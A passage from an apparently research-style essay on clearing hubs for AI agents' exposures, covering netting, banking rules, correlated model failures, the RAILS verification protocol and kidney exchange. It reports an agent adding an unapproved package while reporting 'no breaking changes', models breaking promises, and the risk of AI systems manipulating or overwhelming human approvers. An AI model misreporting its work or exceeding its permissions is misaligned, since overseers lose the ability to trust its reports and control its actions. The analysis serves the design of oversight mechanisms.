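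| What CCPs clear | Expected exposure |
|---|---|
| Interest-rate swaps only | 74% |
| Credit derivatives only | 102% |
| Both, in two separate CCPs | 64% |
| Both, in one CCP | 56% |

This is a good argument for clearing interest-rate swaps, but it doesn't refute the earlier paper. Clearing credit derivatives alone still raised exposure slightly. Exposure was also lower with one CCP than with two, as Duffie and Zhu had shown it always would be. If agents' payments were split among several hubs, their principals would lose some netting for the same reason.

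Exposure can rise even within one class if some parties clear more than others. *Unintended Consequences of Regulating Central Clearing* (D'Erasmo, Erol and Ordoñez, 2025) gives an example in which Bank A owes Bank B 3 and B owes A 2, so B's net exposure to A is 1. If only B's debt moves to a CCP, B owes the CCP 2 and has the whole 3 at risk with A.

D'Erasmo and colleagues looked for this kind of uneven clearing in US data. The six largest banks cleared 33% of their derivatives in 2015, 38% in 2018 and 36.6% at the end of 2021. Among other banks, the share rose from 19% in 2015 to 28% at the end of 2022. The researchers conclude that defaults may now spread further from the largest banks to the rest. The evidence is consistent with this, but the other banks hold only a small fraction of all derivatives, and the shares alone don't show which debts between any two parties were moved to a CCP.

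The same paper gives a reason to clear everything within a group. If A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, all three may fail to pay because each is waiting for the others, even though all could pay if money started moving. The clinic, the laboratory and the insurer (C) have such a circle of debts, and the hub removes it.

### Why the cost mostly doesn't apply to agents

The loss of netting that Duffie and Zhu identified arises only if pairs of parties could have offset the cleared class against the classes left outside the central counterparty. Leaked records and false ratings never offset a bill for laboratory tests, so moving the bill to a hub doesn't remove any netting.

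Their formulas give the expected exposures in the table, which are for one of four parties. The parties have money debts and one other class of exposure, and the two classes have the same expected size when each stands alone.

| Can the other class offset money? | Before clearing the money | After clearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.69σ | 1.89σ |
| No | 2.39σ | 1.89σ |

The parties end up in the same position in both cases, but the hub makes things worse in the first and better in the second. In the second case, money exposure falls from 1.20σ to 0.69σ, and the other 1.20σ of exposure does not change.

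As more parties join, the hub gets better at netting money, but not other exposures. With 101 members, it cuts each member's expected money exposure by 90%. If the other class of exposure is as large as the money exposure was before netting, it makes up 91% of what remains. The equal sizes are an assumption, and even valuing the other class in money is generous, for the same reasons that leaked records are hard to price. But whatever the starting proportions, a hub that nets money well enough leaves its members with exposures that are almost entirely of other kinds.

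Once harm has become a money claim, a hub that takes only some of the debts can increase exposure. Suppose the supplier (D) accepts that it owes the insurer 60 for the wrong order, while the insurer owes D 30 for equipment. If they net the two debts, the insurer has 30 at risk. If the hub takes the equipment bill but not claims for damages, the insurer owes the hub 30 and has the full 60 at risk with D.

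### Losing the power to withhold payment

A party that owes money can also refuse to pay while it has a complaint. If the laboratory misuses the clinic's data and causes a loss of 60, the clinic can hold back 60 of the 100 it owes for tests, provided its contract and the law allow this. It doesn't have to sue first, and it is protected if the laboratory later goes bankrupt.

After novation, the clinic owes the 100 to the hub, which hasn't misused anything. The hub nets that debt against the 90 it owes the clinic, so the clinic must pay 10. The laboratory still receives its 40. The clinic can sue the laboratory for 60, but if the laboratory is bankrupt and pays its creditors 10% of what it owes, the clinic will recover 6.

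This loss is separate from the one in the Duffie and Zhu model. The clinic's data exposure never offset its bill, but while the bill was unpaid, the clinic could respond to misuse by withholding payment. Netting would weaken that response even if the hub let members withhold what they owe, because the clinic would have only 10 to withhold instead of 100.

American consumers once faced a similar problem. A shop could sell a furnace on credit, take the buyer's written promise to pay, and sell that promise to a finance company. If the furnace didn't work, the buyer could refuse to pay the shop. But the finance company could often demand the full price anyway, under a legal doctrine that protects people who buy such promises in good faith.

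The US Federal Trade Commission ended most of this with its Holder Rule, adopted in 1975. The rule makes sellers put a notice in consumer credit contracts that makes anyone who holds the contract "subject to all claims and defenses which the debtor could assert against the seller". The rule also covers many loans that sellers arrange for their customers. Suppose the furnace costs 3,000 and the buyer has paid 500 when it turns out to be worthless. The buyer can refuse to pay the other 2,500 and can claim back the 500. The notice doesn't let the buyer recover more from the finance company than the buyer has paid.

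The Commission's main objection was that the old doctrine separated the buyer's duty to pay from the seller's duty to perform. It also thought finance companies were better placed to deal with bad sellers. A consumer may meet a seller only once, while a finance company buys many contracts from the same seller, can refuse to buy more, and can make the seller reimburse it.

A clearing hub would be in a similar position, since it would see complaints from many members and could charge the member at fault. But the Holder Rule protects consumers, so it wouldn't cover a clinic. In business dealings, the US Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a buyer agree in advance not to raise complaints about the seller against a company that buys the debt in good faith. Members of a hub might have to sign a similar agreement.

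A hub also has a good reason to insist on payment. The laboratory joined partly to be sure of being paid, and a clinic that is short of cash might invent a complaint. Suppose the hub instead lets the clinic deduct its 60. The clinic, which was due to pay 10, now receives 50. To balance its books, the hub must take the 60 from the laboratory, which was due to receive 40 and now has to pay 20. The hub therefore has to decide whether the laboratory misused the data, and it bears the loss if the laboratory can't pay the 20.

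Even without netting, withholding payment works only if the injured party discovers the misuse before it pays and owes money to whoever caused the harm. The patients in the files usually owe the laboratory nothing, and a buyer that uses x402 pays before the seller delivers. A hub therefore takes this remedy mainly from businesses that buy from each other on account, which also gain the most from netting.

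### How regulators add risks that don't offset

Financial regulators already have to decide which risks a bank may offset against each other and which it must add up. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, did this in its standardised approach to counterparty credit risk (2014).

Under the approach, a bank that has a valid netting agreement with a counterparty can net the present values of all their contracts, because these are sums of money. For possible future changes in those values, the bank sorts the contracts into hedging sets, within which opposite positions may offset each other fully or in part. It then adds up the results for the sets without any offset between them.

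Each pair of currencies is a hedging set. Suppose a bank has one contract to buy euros worth 100 with dollars and another, with the same counterparty, to sell euros worth 70 for dollars. Both contracts have at least a year to run. They belong to the same set, so the bank multiplies the difference of 30 by the prescribed 4% to get 1.2.

If the second contract is for pounds instead of euros, the bank must calculate 4% of 100 and 4% of 70 separately and add them, which gives 6.8. The true risk may be smaller because the euro and the pound often move together against the dollar, but the rule doesn't account for that.

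Shares get partial credit. If a bank's positions in two companies' shares would each require 10 and point in opposite directions, the rule combines them as

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.25 × 10 × 10) ≈ 12.2.

The result lies between zero and 20, which full offset and adding would give respectively. The 0.25 comes from the Committee's assumption that each share has a 50% correlation with the market as a whole.

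CCPs follow a similar principle when they set margin. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012), issued by a committee of central banks and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, let a CCP reduce margin across two products only if their risks are significantly and reliably correlated. The CCP must also consider how that correlation might change in a crisis. For example, a CCP might ask for only 40 in total margin on two positions that could each lose 100 but usually move in opposite directions. If both lose 100, it will be short by 160.

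A clearing hub would have no such record for agents' other exposures. For example, there are no years of data showing that leaks by laboratories reliably fell whenever insurers' agents deleted fewer files. By these standards, a hub that could price both risks should add them, much as privacy budgets add up losses from separate questions. If it couldn't price them, it should list them separately, since a single exposure score such as the one *RAILS* proposes would hide which risks it combined.

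Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply a similar separation to agents. For each kind of reversible harm, they subtract what the owner's safeguards could prevent or reverse in time from what the agent could cause. They never offset one kind of harm against another, or one party's exposure against another's. For irreversible harm, they subtract nothing and instead set a maximum probability, reasoning that safeguards that act afterwards come too late.

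Adding risks together can overstate the total. If two independent risks have standard deviations of 100 and 70, their sum has a standard deviation of about 122, not 170. It would be 170 only if the two always moved together, and agents' risks may come closer to that than you might expect.

### When many agents share a model

A flaw in a shared model may affect many agents at once, so an insurer needs a much larger reserve when all its customers' agents run on that model. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, prove that adding more agents does not dilute this part of the risk.

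In the simplest version of their model, each agent has losses of its own, averaging μ, and with probability p a flaw in the shared model costs every agent a further M. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Let τ be the share of cases left out of that average, here 95%. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

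Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

provided that p is no greater than 1 − τ.

Suppose each agent independently loses an average of 1 a month, and each month there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that costs every agent 100. The average loss is 2 per agent. Months with a shared flaw make up a fifth of the worst 5% of months, so the expected shortfall per agent, which is the average loss in those worst months, is 100/5 + 1 = 21. This is the same for a thousand agents as for a million, whereas without the shared flaw it would approach 1 as the number of agents grew.

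If each agent instead had its own independent 1% chance of a flaw that cost it 100, the expected shortfall per agent would approach the average loss of 2. A hub that assumed independence when the flaw was shared would collect only about a tenth of what it needed. These numbers are invented, and Nagaraj and Lee's figures are also illustrative, not estimates from real deployments.

Using different models helps, though perhaps less than the number of suppliers suggests. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven language models trade in 64 market scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. If N models have an average correlation of ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

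(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks only the first term. A single model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. That limits the reduction in standard deviation to about 31%.

More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a supplier made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be. The results also concern trading decisions, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same happens elsewhere.

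Similar behaviour among agents can make prices more accurate, but it can also lead the agents to make the same mistake at once. In one simulated market, prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same commentary, which understated the asset's value by 25–30%, a market made up entirely of language models had pricing errors five to seven times the baseline.

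Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. They also used a compression program to estimate how much structure the models' writing had in common. The pairs with the most similar writing scored an average of 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing unlike models might halve the shared mistakes, but it wouldn't eliminate them. Answering test questions is also very different from handling patient files, and the study shows an association rather than the effect of swapping one model for another.

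Agents could also create a common risk by relying on one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that have nothing in common except that they copy each other more under stress. Suppose each agent would lose 1 on its own, and its loss grows by 20% of the others' average loss in calm times and 60% in a crisis. The average loss is then 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 in calm times and 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in a crisis, regardless of how many agents there are or which models they use.

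Two opposite exposures may also fail to balance in practice when the agents share a flaw. If the clinic's and the laboratory's agents run on the same model, one flaw could leak both sets of patient files on the same day. Each organisation would then have to compensate its own patients just when the other was least able to reimburse it.

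## What can a clearing hub still do?

Some financial contracts don't suit a central counterparty (CCP) either. Regulators have had to decide which contracts should be cleared through a CCP and what to require of the rest, and both sets of rules offer guidance on exposures that a hub can't net.

### Which obligations are fit for clearing

The EU's main law on derivatives, known as EMIR, makes firms send some classes of privately negotiated contracts to a CCP. Under Article 5(4), which the EU markets regulator ESMA publishes in its online rulebook, the choice of classes must take three things into account:

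- how far the contracts' terms and processing are standardised
- how large and liquid the market is
- whether fair, reliable and generally accepted prices are available

These criteria determine when clearing becomes compulsory, and a CCP can get permission to clear a class before then. But they are also a fair guide to what a CCP can handle, since it has to revalue positions every day and sell off those of a member that fails. The FCA's *Article 7 Criteria to be assessed by Bank of England*, the British version of the detailed rules, covers whether contracts use common documents such as master netting agreements, and whether enough of a market would remain if a clearing member defaulted.

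We can apply the three criteria to what the clinic (A), the laboratory (B), the insurer (C) and the supplier (D) owe each other.

| Obligation | Standard terms? | A liquid market? | A reliable price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for tests | Yes | Not needed if the debt is fixed and soon due | Yes, the sum on the bill |
| Keeping 1,000 records safe | Possible | No | No |
| Making good a deleted ledger | Hard, because each case differs | No | Sometimes, such as the 60 it costs to reconstruct |
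| Making good a false rating | Hard | No | No |
| Not training on someone's data | Possible | No | Only if the parties agree on one |

A hub could help with the first column by publishing standard terms for its members' agents. These terms would make disputes easier to settle, but they wouldn't create buyers or prices.

The question about default is even harder for promises. If a bank fails, its CCP can sell the bank's interest-rate swaps to other members. Nobody else can take over the clinic's promise not to train on the laboratory's data, because the clinic has the data.

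### What regulators require of the other contracts

ESMA's *Article 9 Reporting obligation* requires firms to report every derivative contract, whether or not a CCP clears it, to a central database called a trade repository by the next working day.

Article 11, also in ESMA's rulebook, adds rules for uncleared contracts. Firms must confirm the terms promptly, compare their records and have a process for spotting and resolving disputes early. Financial firms, and other companies that are larger users of derivatives, must also revalue their contracts every day, using a model if there is no market price, and exchange collateral. Financial firms must hold capital against any risk the collateral doesn't cover.

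A hub could require reporting, confirmation of terms and dispute handling for every kind of exposure, because these don't depend on a price as collateral and capital do. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/2251* (2016), as at a CCP, initial margin covers the period until the firm has sold or hedged the position. Nobody can sell or hedge the exposure from a leaked diagnosis, so there is no such period for margin to cover.

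Regulators sometimes track exposures without requiring collateral for them. Uncleared options on single shares and share indices are exempt from the collateral rule, but ESMA and two other EU authorities must monitor how those exposures develop and report at least every three years. These options have prices, so they are easier to monitor than patient files would be.

### RAILS

*RAILS*, the June 2026 protocol for deciding whether agents did what they agreed to do, is the most detailed proposal for a clearing hub, and none of its seven components nets anything. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work for the company that is developing it, so they are describing and testing their own system. It would work like this:

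1. Before any work starts, both sides sign a machine-readable agreement, the Obligation Object. It sets out the task, what the agent must not do, the tests for success, the weakest evidence the parties will accept, and the terms for payment and appeals.
2. The hub estimates the risk, which determines who will check the work and how much collateral the agent must post.
3. The agent does the job. It and any outside systems involved submit evidence, and each item gets a grade.
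4. Several verifiers check the evidence. They can be simple programs, language models or people. Each gives a verdict and lists the evidence behind it.
5. The hub ignores any verifier that relied on evidence below the agreed minimum. It combines the other verdicts and decides whether the agent did the job and kept to the rules, who was at fault, and how large the loss was.
6. The hub instructs a payment system to pay, refund or hold money. These instructions are provisional at first. They become final when the evidence meets the minimum, confidence is high enough, the verifiers have no unresolved conflict and the time for appeals has run out.

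The weakest evidence is the agent's own report, followed by a report the agent has signed. A signature from an outside witness and a receipt from an independent system are stronger. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan don't rank these two against each other, because they establish different things. An attestation from sealed hardware is stronger than both, and a mathematical proof is strongest of all.

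In the main example, a company, Acme, pays an agent $1,500 to fix a bug that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent posts $500 as collateral. Under the agreement, the agent can't add outside software packages without approval, and Acme wants hardware-attested evidence before releasing the fee.

The agent fixes the bug but adds a package without asking. Its report reads "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." Of the six verifiers, only a simple rule checker flags a problem. A human reviewer overlooks the package. A language model also approves the work, but it lists the agent's own report among its evidence, so the hub ignores its verdict.

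The hub concludes that the agent did the job but broke a rule, and puts the loss at $200, the cost of removing the package. It releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 and holds the $500 until the 24-hour appeal period ends.

The rule checker caught the violation, so ignoring the language model made no difference to the outcome, although De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan present this as a success for the evidence minimum. Their default method for combining verdicts is a weighted majority. Four of the five remaining verifiers approved the work, so a majority vote with equal weights would have missed the problem. The example instead treats one failed rule check as decisive, which seems right, but a hub would have to adopt that as a separate rule.

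A second example resembles the wrong order in the four-agent case. A shopping agent is allowed to spend up to $60 on a 100-watt laptop charger but buys a 65-watt one for $45. The payment is valid and the shop delivers what the agent ordered, so a card company would find no grounds for a dispute. A hub that compares the delivery with the original request would find the mistake.

Provisional settlement works for these cases because payments can be reversed. If Acme's agent had deleted the company's only customer list or emailed it to a stranger, holding the fee for 24 hours would not have undone either action. For such actions, the hub has to step in before the agent acts.

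### Where the comparison with a CCP stops

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan compare their system, RAILS, to a CCP that demands more margin from riskier members, but they also describe the limits of the comparison. A CCP deals with financial risk and responds to more of it mainly by asking for more collateral. RAILS also has to deal with bad work, unclear fault and weak evidence, so it can add verifiers and delay settlement as well.

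RAILS differs more from a CCP in who bears losses. A CCP owns a pool of money and pays members when another member fails. RAILS would decide what should happen to collateral, but other institutions would hold it and share out any losses. If the clinic couldn't pay its bill, RAILS itself would not pay the laboratory.

The system also has a formal guarantee that no significant payment rests on evidence below the minimum the parties chose, provided that the evidence is graded correctly and verifiers report honestly what they relied on. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the verdict is right, the minimum is high enough or the collateral matches the loss. Physical attacks on sealed hardware, such as the one that recovered keys for signing attestations, could let a forger produce evidence with the second-highest grade.

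### What a single score can hide

RAILS combines six inputs into one exposure score for each job: the scope of the agent's authority, the money at stake, how ambiguous the instructions are, how irreversible the agent's actions are, the agent's record, and how sensitive the field is. The score puts the job into one of four bands, which determine how much checking it needs. Jobs in the lowest band need a single automatic check and no collateral, while those in the highest need several verifiers including a human, delayed settlement, and full collateral.

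The standard version of the score is a weighted sum. In the invented example below, the six inputs each run from 0 to 10 and have equal weight.

| Input | Delete the only copy of a ledger | Redraft a document that has a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 2 | 4 |
| Money at stake | 2 | 4 |
| Ambiguity | 2 | 4 |
| Irreversibility | 10 | 0 |
| Agent's record | 2 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.3 |

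Both jobs would get the same checks, although a mistake in the first would be permanent. If the same deletion were assigned to an agent with a clean record, scoring 0 instead of 2, the average would fall to 3, but the ledger would be just as hard to recover. Averaging the scores offsets a high risk of one kind with low risks of another, much as netting would.

Giving irreversibility more weight helps only up to a point. If the weights add up to 1, an input with weight w can contribute at most 10w. To push a job into the top band by itself, it needs

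10w ≥ x,

where x is the score at which the top band begins. If x is above 5, w must be more than one half, and only one input can have that much weight. A weighted average could therefore guarantee full checks for the most irreversible jobs or for the most sensitive ones, but not for both. For all six inputs to have this power, x could be no higher than 10/6, or about 1.7, and most ordinary jobs would end up in the top band.

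RAILS also permits other formulas, as long as more risk of any kind never lowers the score. A hub could use the highest of the six inputs instead of their average, so that any one of them could trigger full checks. But the hub would then miss jobs that are moderately risky in several ways, which an average catches. It seems better to first apply a separate limit to each kind of exposure, then use the combined score only to allocate checks among the jobs that pass. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan already handle evidence this way, refusing to rank witnesses against receipts.

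Scoring each job separately also misses exposure that builds up over many jobs. If the clinic sends the laboratory ten records in each of 100 small jobs, every job may fall into the lowest band, yet the laboratory ends up with 1,000 records. The agent's track record doesn't show this, because it measures past reliability. The hub would need to keep a running total of the records sent.

### Seven jobs that don't depend on netting

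A hub could do at least seven useful things about exposures that it can't net.

| Job | What the hub needs | What it decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a register of gross exposures by kind | Reports from both sides of each dealing | Whether the two reports match | Members don't report a disclosure, or don't notice it |
| Set limits | The register and a ceiling for each kind | Whether a member may take on more | The ceiling is a guess, or members deal outside the hub |
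| Hold irreversible actions | Notice of what an agent is about to do | Whether to allow it, delay it or ask the principal | The agent's tool is wrongly labelled as reversible, or people approve everything |
| Verify work | The agreement and graded evidence | Whether the agent kept to the agreement | The evidence is forged, or a breach leaves none |
| Find fault | Logs and a record of who hired whom | Who caused the loss | Several agents contributed, or a log is missing |
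| Suspend members | Confirmed breaches | Who may go on dealing | An owner returns under a new name, or an innocent member loses its business |
| Hear from injured outsiders | A complaint from someone who isn't a member | Who must answer it and what evidence to keep | The victim doesn't know about the harm or the hub |

Unlike a limit on net debt, a limit on gross exposure applies to what a party holds, regardless of what it has sent out. Suppose the hub lets the laboratory hold at most 1,500 records from other organisations. The laboratory already has 1,000 from the clinic, so it could accept 500 more next month. After that, it would have to show that it had deleted some before it could take any others.

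A hub has to choose which actions to hold, because Waghmare and Sufi's irreversible class includes every email. It could hold only the deletion of data without a backup, the first transfer of confidential records to a new recipient, and orders above a certain size that the buyer can't cancel.

To determine fault, RAILS treats each delegation as a new signed agreement. In one example, a logistics agent hires a broker's agent, which hires a carrier's agent, which agrees to fees above the original limit. The chain of agreements would show what each agent had promised, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the blame between the carrier that overspent and the broker that chose it. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list this as an open problem. They also leave open who may challenge a decision once the appeal period is over, which would matter to a patient who learns of a leak two years later.

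### Incentives beyond money

Several of these ideas also appear in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a broader plan from Google DeepMind by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues. It starts from the possibility that many specialised agents working together could become as capable as a general human-level AI, even if no single one of them is. It recommends keeping such agents in a controlled market whose rules reward safe behaviour, and argues that this requires going beyond "a single, fungible currency".

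An agent's reward could depend, for example, on whether it followed agreed principles or passed checks on how it worked. Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful agents would otherwise lose business, because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more. They would also tax agents for the harm they do to others, so an agent that made a shared database worse by filling it with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee.

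The certificates and taxes still work through money, and only the conditions for earning or losing it are non-monetary. The right tax for clogging a database can be set because the extra computing has a cost, but the right tax for exposing a patient's file is as uncertain as the right compensation.

The parts of the plan that control access avoid this problem. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and data it could use. Its identity, and that of any agent it created, would be tied to a verified legal owner, making it harder for an owner to escape a bad record by renaming an agent. If an agent broke trust, the market could cancel its credentials and freeze its deposit at once. The threat of losing access to other members' data would give a clinic a reason not to misuse it, even if nobody could put a price on the misuse.

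The Agentic Risk Standard pays the user who ordered the job, but Tomašev and colleagues would let the deposit of an agent that caused harm go to the injured party. That could compensate a patient, if the market's rules counted patients as injured parties. An independent AI system would first have to confirm that the agent had been malicious or negligent.

Nobody has tested this framework as a whole. Its holds rely on people to approve actions that affect the outside world, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might manipulate those people or send more requests than they can check.

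### How kidney exchanges manage without netting

Kidney exchanges already clear things that aren't interchangeable and have no price, since paying donors is illegal almost everywhere. About 40% of living donors are incompatible with the person they want to help. If two such donors each match the other's intended recipient, they can swap. Barkel, Colley and colleagues' *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) surveys how programmes find these swaps.

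A programme first works out which donors could give to which patients. It then looks for cycles, in which each donor gives to the next patient until the last gives to the first. It also looks for chains, which start with a volunteer who wants no kidney in return. If |c| is the number of transplants in a possible cycle or chain c, and x_c is 1 if the programme selects it and 0 if not, the basic problem is to maximise

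Σ |c| · x_c,

provided that no donor or patient appears in more than one selected cycle or chain.

Suppose donor 1 can give to patient 2, donor 2 to patients 1 and 3, donor 3 to patients 1 and 4, and donor 4 to patient 3. The longest cycle runs from pair 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, which gives three transplants but leaves pair 4 with nobody to swap with. Two separate swaps, one between pairs 1 and 2 and one between pairs 3 and 4, are the best plan because they give four transplants.

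Computers can solve this problem quickly if only two-way swaps are allowed or if cycles can have any length. The problem is NP-hard if cycles are capped at three pairs or some higher number, as they are in many programmes, so probably no method is fast for every large pool. Most exact methods use integer programming, a standard technique for choosing the best combination of yes-or-no options.

A clearing house can cancel a cycle of equal debts, but cancelling a cycle of kidney donations would leave every patient ill. A kidney exchange programme creates value by finding the cycle and making sure that every donation in it takes place.

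### When a link breaks

Programmes limit the length of cycles because one failure can stop all the transplants in a cycle. A chain can still deliver everything up to the break, as *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016) points out. If each of k planned transplants independently has a chance p of going ahead, the expected numbers are

cycle: k · pᵏ

chain: p + p² + … + pᵏ.

With p = 0.9, a cycle of six yields 3.2 transplants on average, a chain of six yields 4.2, and three separate two-way swaps yield 4.9.

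Many plans fail before surgery, often because a final test shows that a donor and a patient don't match. In Canada, 62% of planned cycles and chains with six transplants failed between 2009 and 2018, according to *A Feasibility-Seeking Approach to Two-stage Robust Optimization in Kidney Exchange* (2022), and the programme could repair only 10% of the failures. Half of the planned cycles and chains with three transplants or fewer succeeded.

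Kidney exchange chains rarely break once the transplants have begun. *Broken Chains and Reneging* (Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 1,748 transplants that the largest US programme had arranged since 2008. Of 344 chains, 20 broke (5.8%), as did one of 78 cycles. The most common cause was a medical problem that a donor developed while waiting. Of 407 donors who had to wait more than a day after their own patient received a kidney, only six (1.5%) backed out without a convincing medical reason. An earlier simulation had used a rate of 5% a month.

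When a broken chain leaves a patient without a donor, the programme also gives high priority to ending a new chain with that patient, even if another plan would produce more transplants. Every patient in a broken chain eventually received a kidney, usually within six months of rejoining the pool.

A hub for agents could borrow several of these methods. Suppose the clinic can translate a leaflet for the laboratory, the laboratory can check data for the insurer, and the insurer can fill in forms for the clinic. The hub could arrange the three-way swap without pricing any of the jobs. It could also have a replacement ready in case one agent failed. Spain's kidney programme does something similar when it chooses the plan with the most backup links from among otherwise equal plans.

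The order of events also matters. In a kidney chain, each patient can receive a kidney before their donor gives one, so if a donor backs out, the pairs further along still have a donor to offer. A cycle can't be ordered this way because at least one donor would have to give before their patient receives, so many programmes carry out all the operations at the same time. Agents could similarly place finished work in escrow and release it all at once.

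Agents may be less dependable than kidney donors, who undergo medical and psychiatric checks and usually want to help someone they love. In Wei and colleagues' test, the lowest rate at which models broke promises that nobody had cancelled was 8%. Even at that rate, all six promises in a sequence would be kept only 61% of the time. Matching also does nothing about exposures that already exist, such as the 1,000 records that the clinic and the laboratory each hold.

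### Delay and mistaken refusals

Kidney exchange also shows how slow such a system can be. Canada's programme looks for matches every four months, according to *Foundations and principles of the Canadian living donor paired exchange program*. Waiting lets more pairs join, which improves the choice of matches. In the US programme that Cowan and colleagues studied, about 3,500 match offers in 2016 led to 399 transplants.

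Agents usually need answers much sooner. Tying up $500 of collateral for two days, as in the Acme example, would cost about 14 cents at 5% annual interest. The wait may cost far more if other work depends on the answer. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that a $5 job can't justify six verifiers. The average x402 payment is much smaller, at 26 cents.

A hub will also refuse some good work. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan had nine language models judge 180 invented reports of completed jobs. On reports backed only by the agent's own word, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that approved no defective work approved only 42–50% of the good work. Every model that approved more than 70% of the good work also approved at least 43% of the defective work. On pairs of reports that differed only in whether the work was sound, no model approved the honest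 report more often than the false one.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs are defective and each costs $200 if approved. A judge that refuses all 50 and approves half the good jobs prevents $10,000 in losses but also refuses 475 good jobs. If refusing a good job costs more than about $21, approving everything would be cheaper.

RAILS let through none of the defective work in this test because it did not rely on the agent's word. In a separate simulation, a fixed requirement for hardware-attested evidence stopped every job. Accepting weaker evidence for small jobs raised the share that cleared to 40.7%, but some defective work also got through. A hub therefore has to give up some safety for each increase in approvals, though De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan estimate the remaining exposure at about 1/940 of what a lenient language model would allow.

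A strict minimum can also exclude useful evidence. In some test cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. RAILS could not use these notes and declined to settle, while Claude Opus 4.8 read them and caught all but one of the defects.

### A hub that knows too much

To do these jobs, a hub would have to collect information that its members might prefer to keep to themselves. The register would show which organisations hold whose records, and the hold system would show which files have no backup. The evidence in a dispute about a medical record might include the record itself. As in Denning's model, the combined file would need at least as much protection as the most sensitive item in it.

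A hub that kept copies of the clinic's and the laboratory's records would add to the exposure it is meant to control. At the 1% leak rate assumed earlier, the swap leaves almost 40 expected victims a year. A third copy at an equally secure hub would raise that to 2,000 × (1 − 0.99³), or about 59.

The hub could reduce this risk by storing only a count, a category and the names of the two organisations for each disclosure, and by deleting evidence when a decision becomes final. But early deletion would hurt patients who discover a leak years later, and counts would not show how many patients appear in both sets of records. If a patient asked the hub who had a copy of her file, it could tell her that the laboratory held 1,000 of the clinic's records, but not whether hers was one of them.
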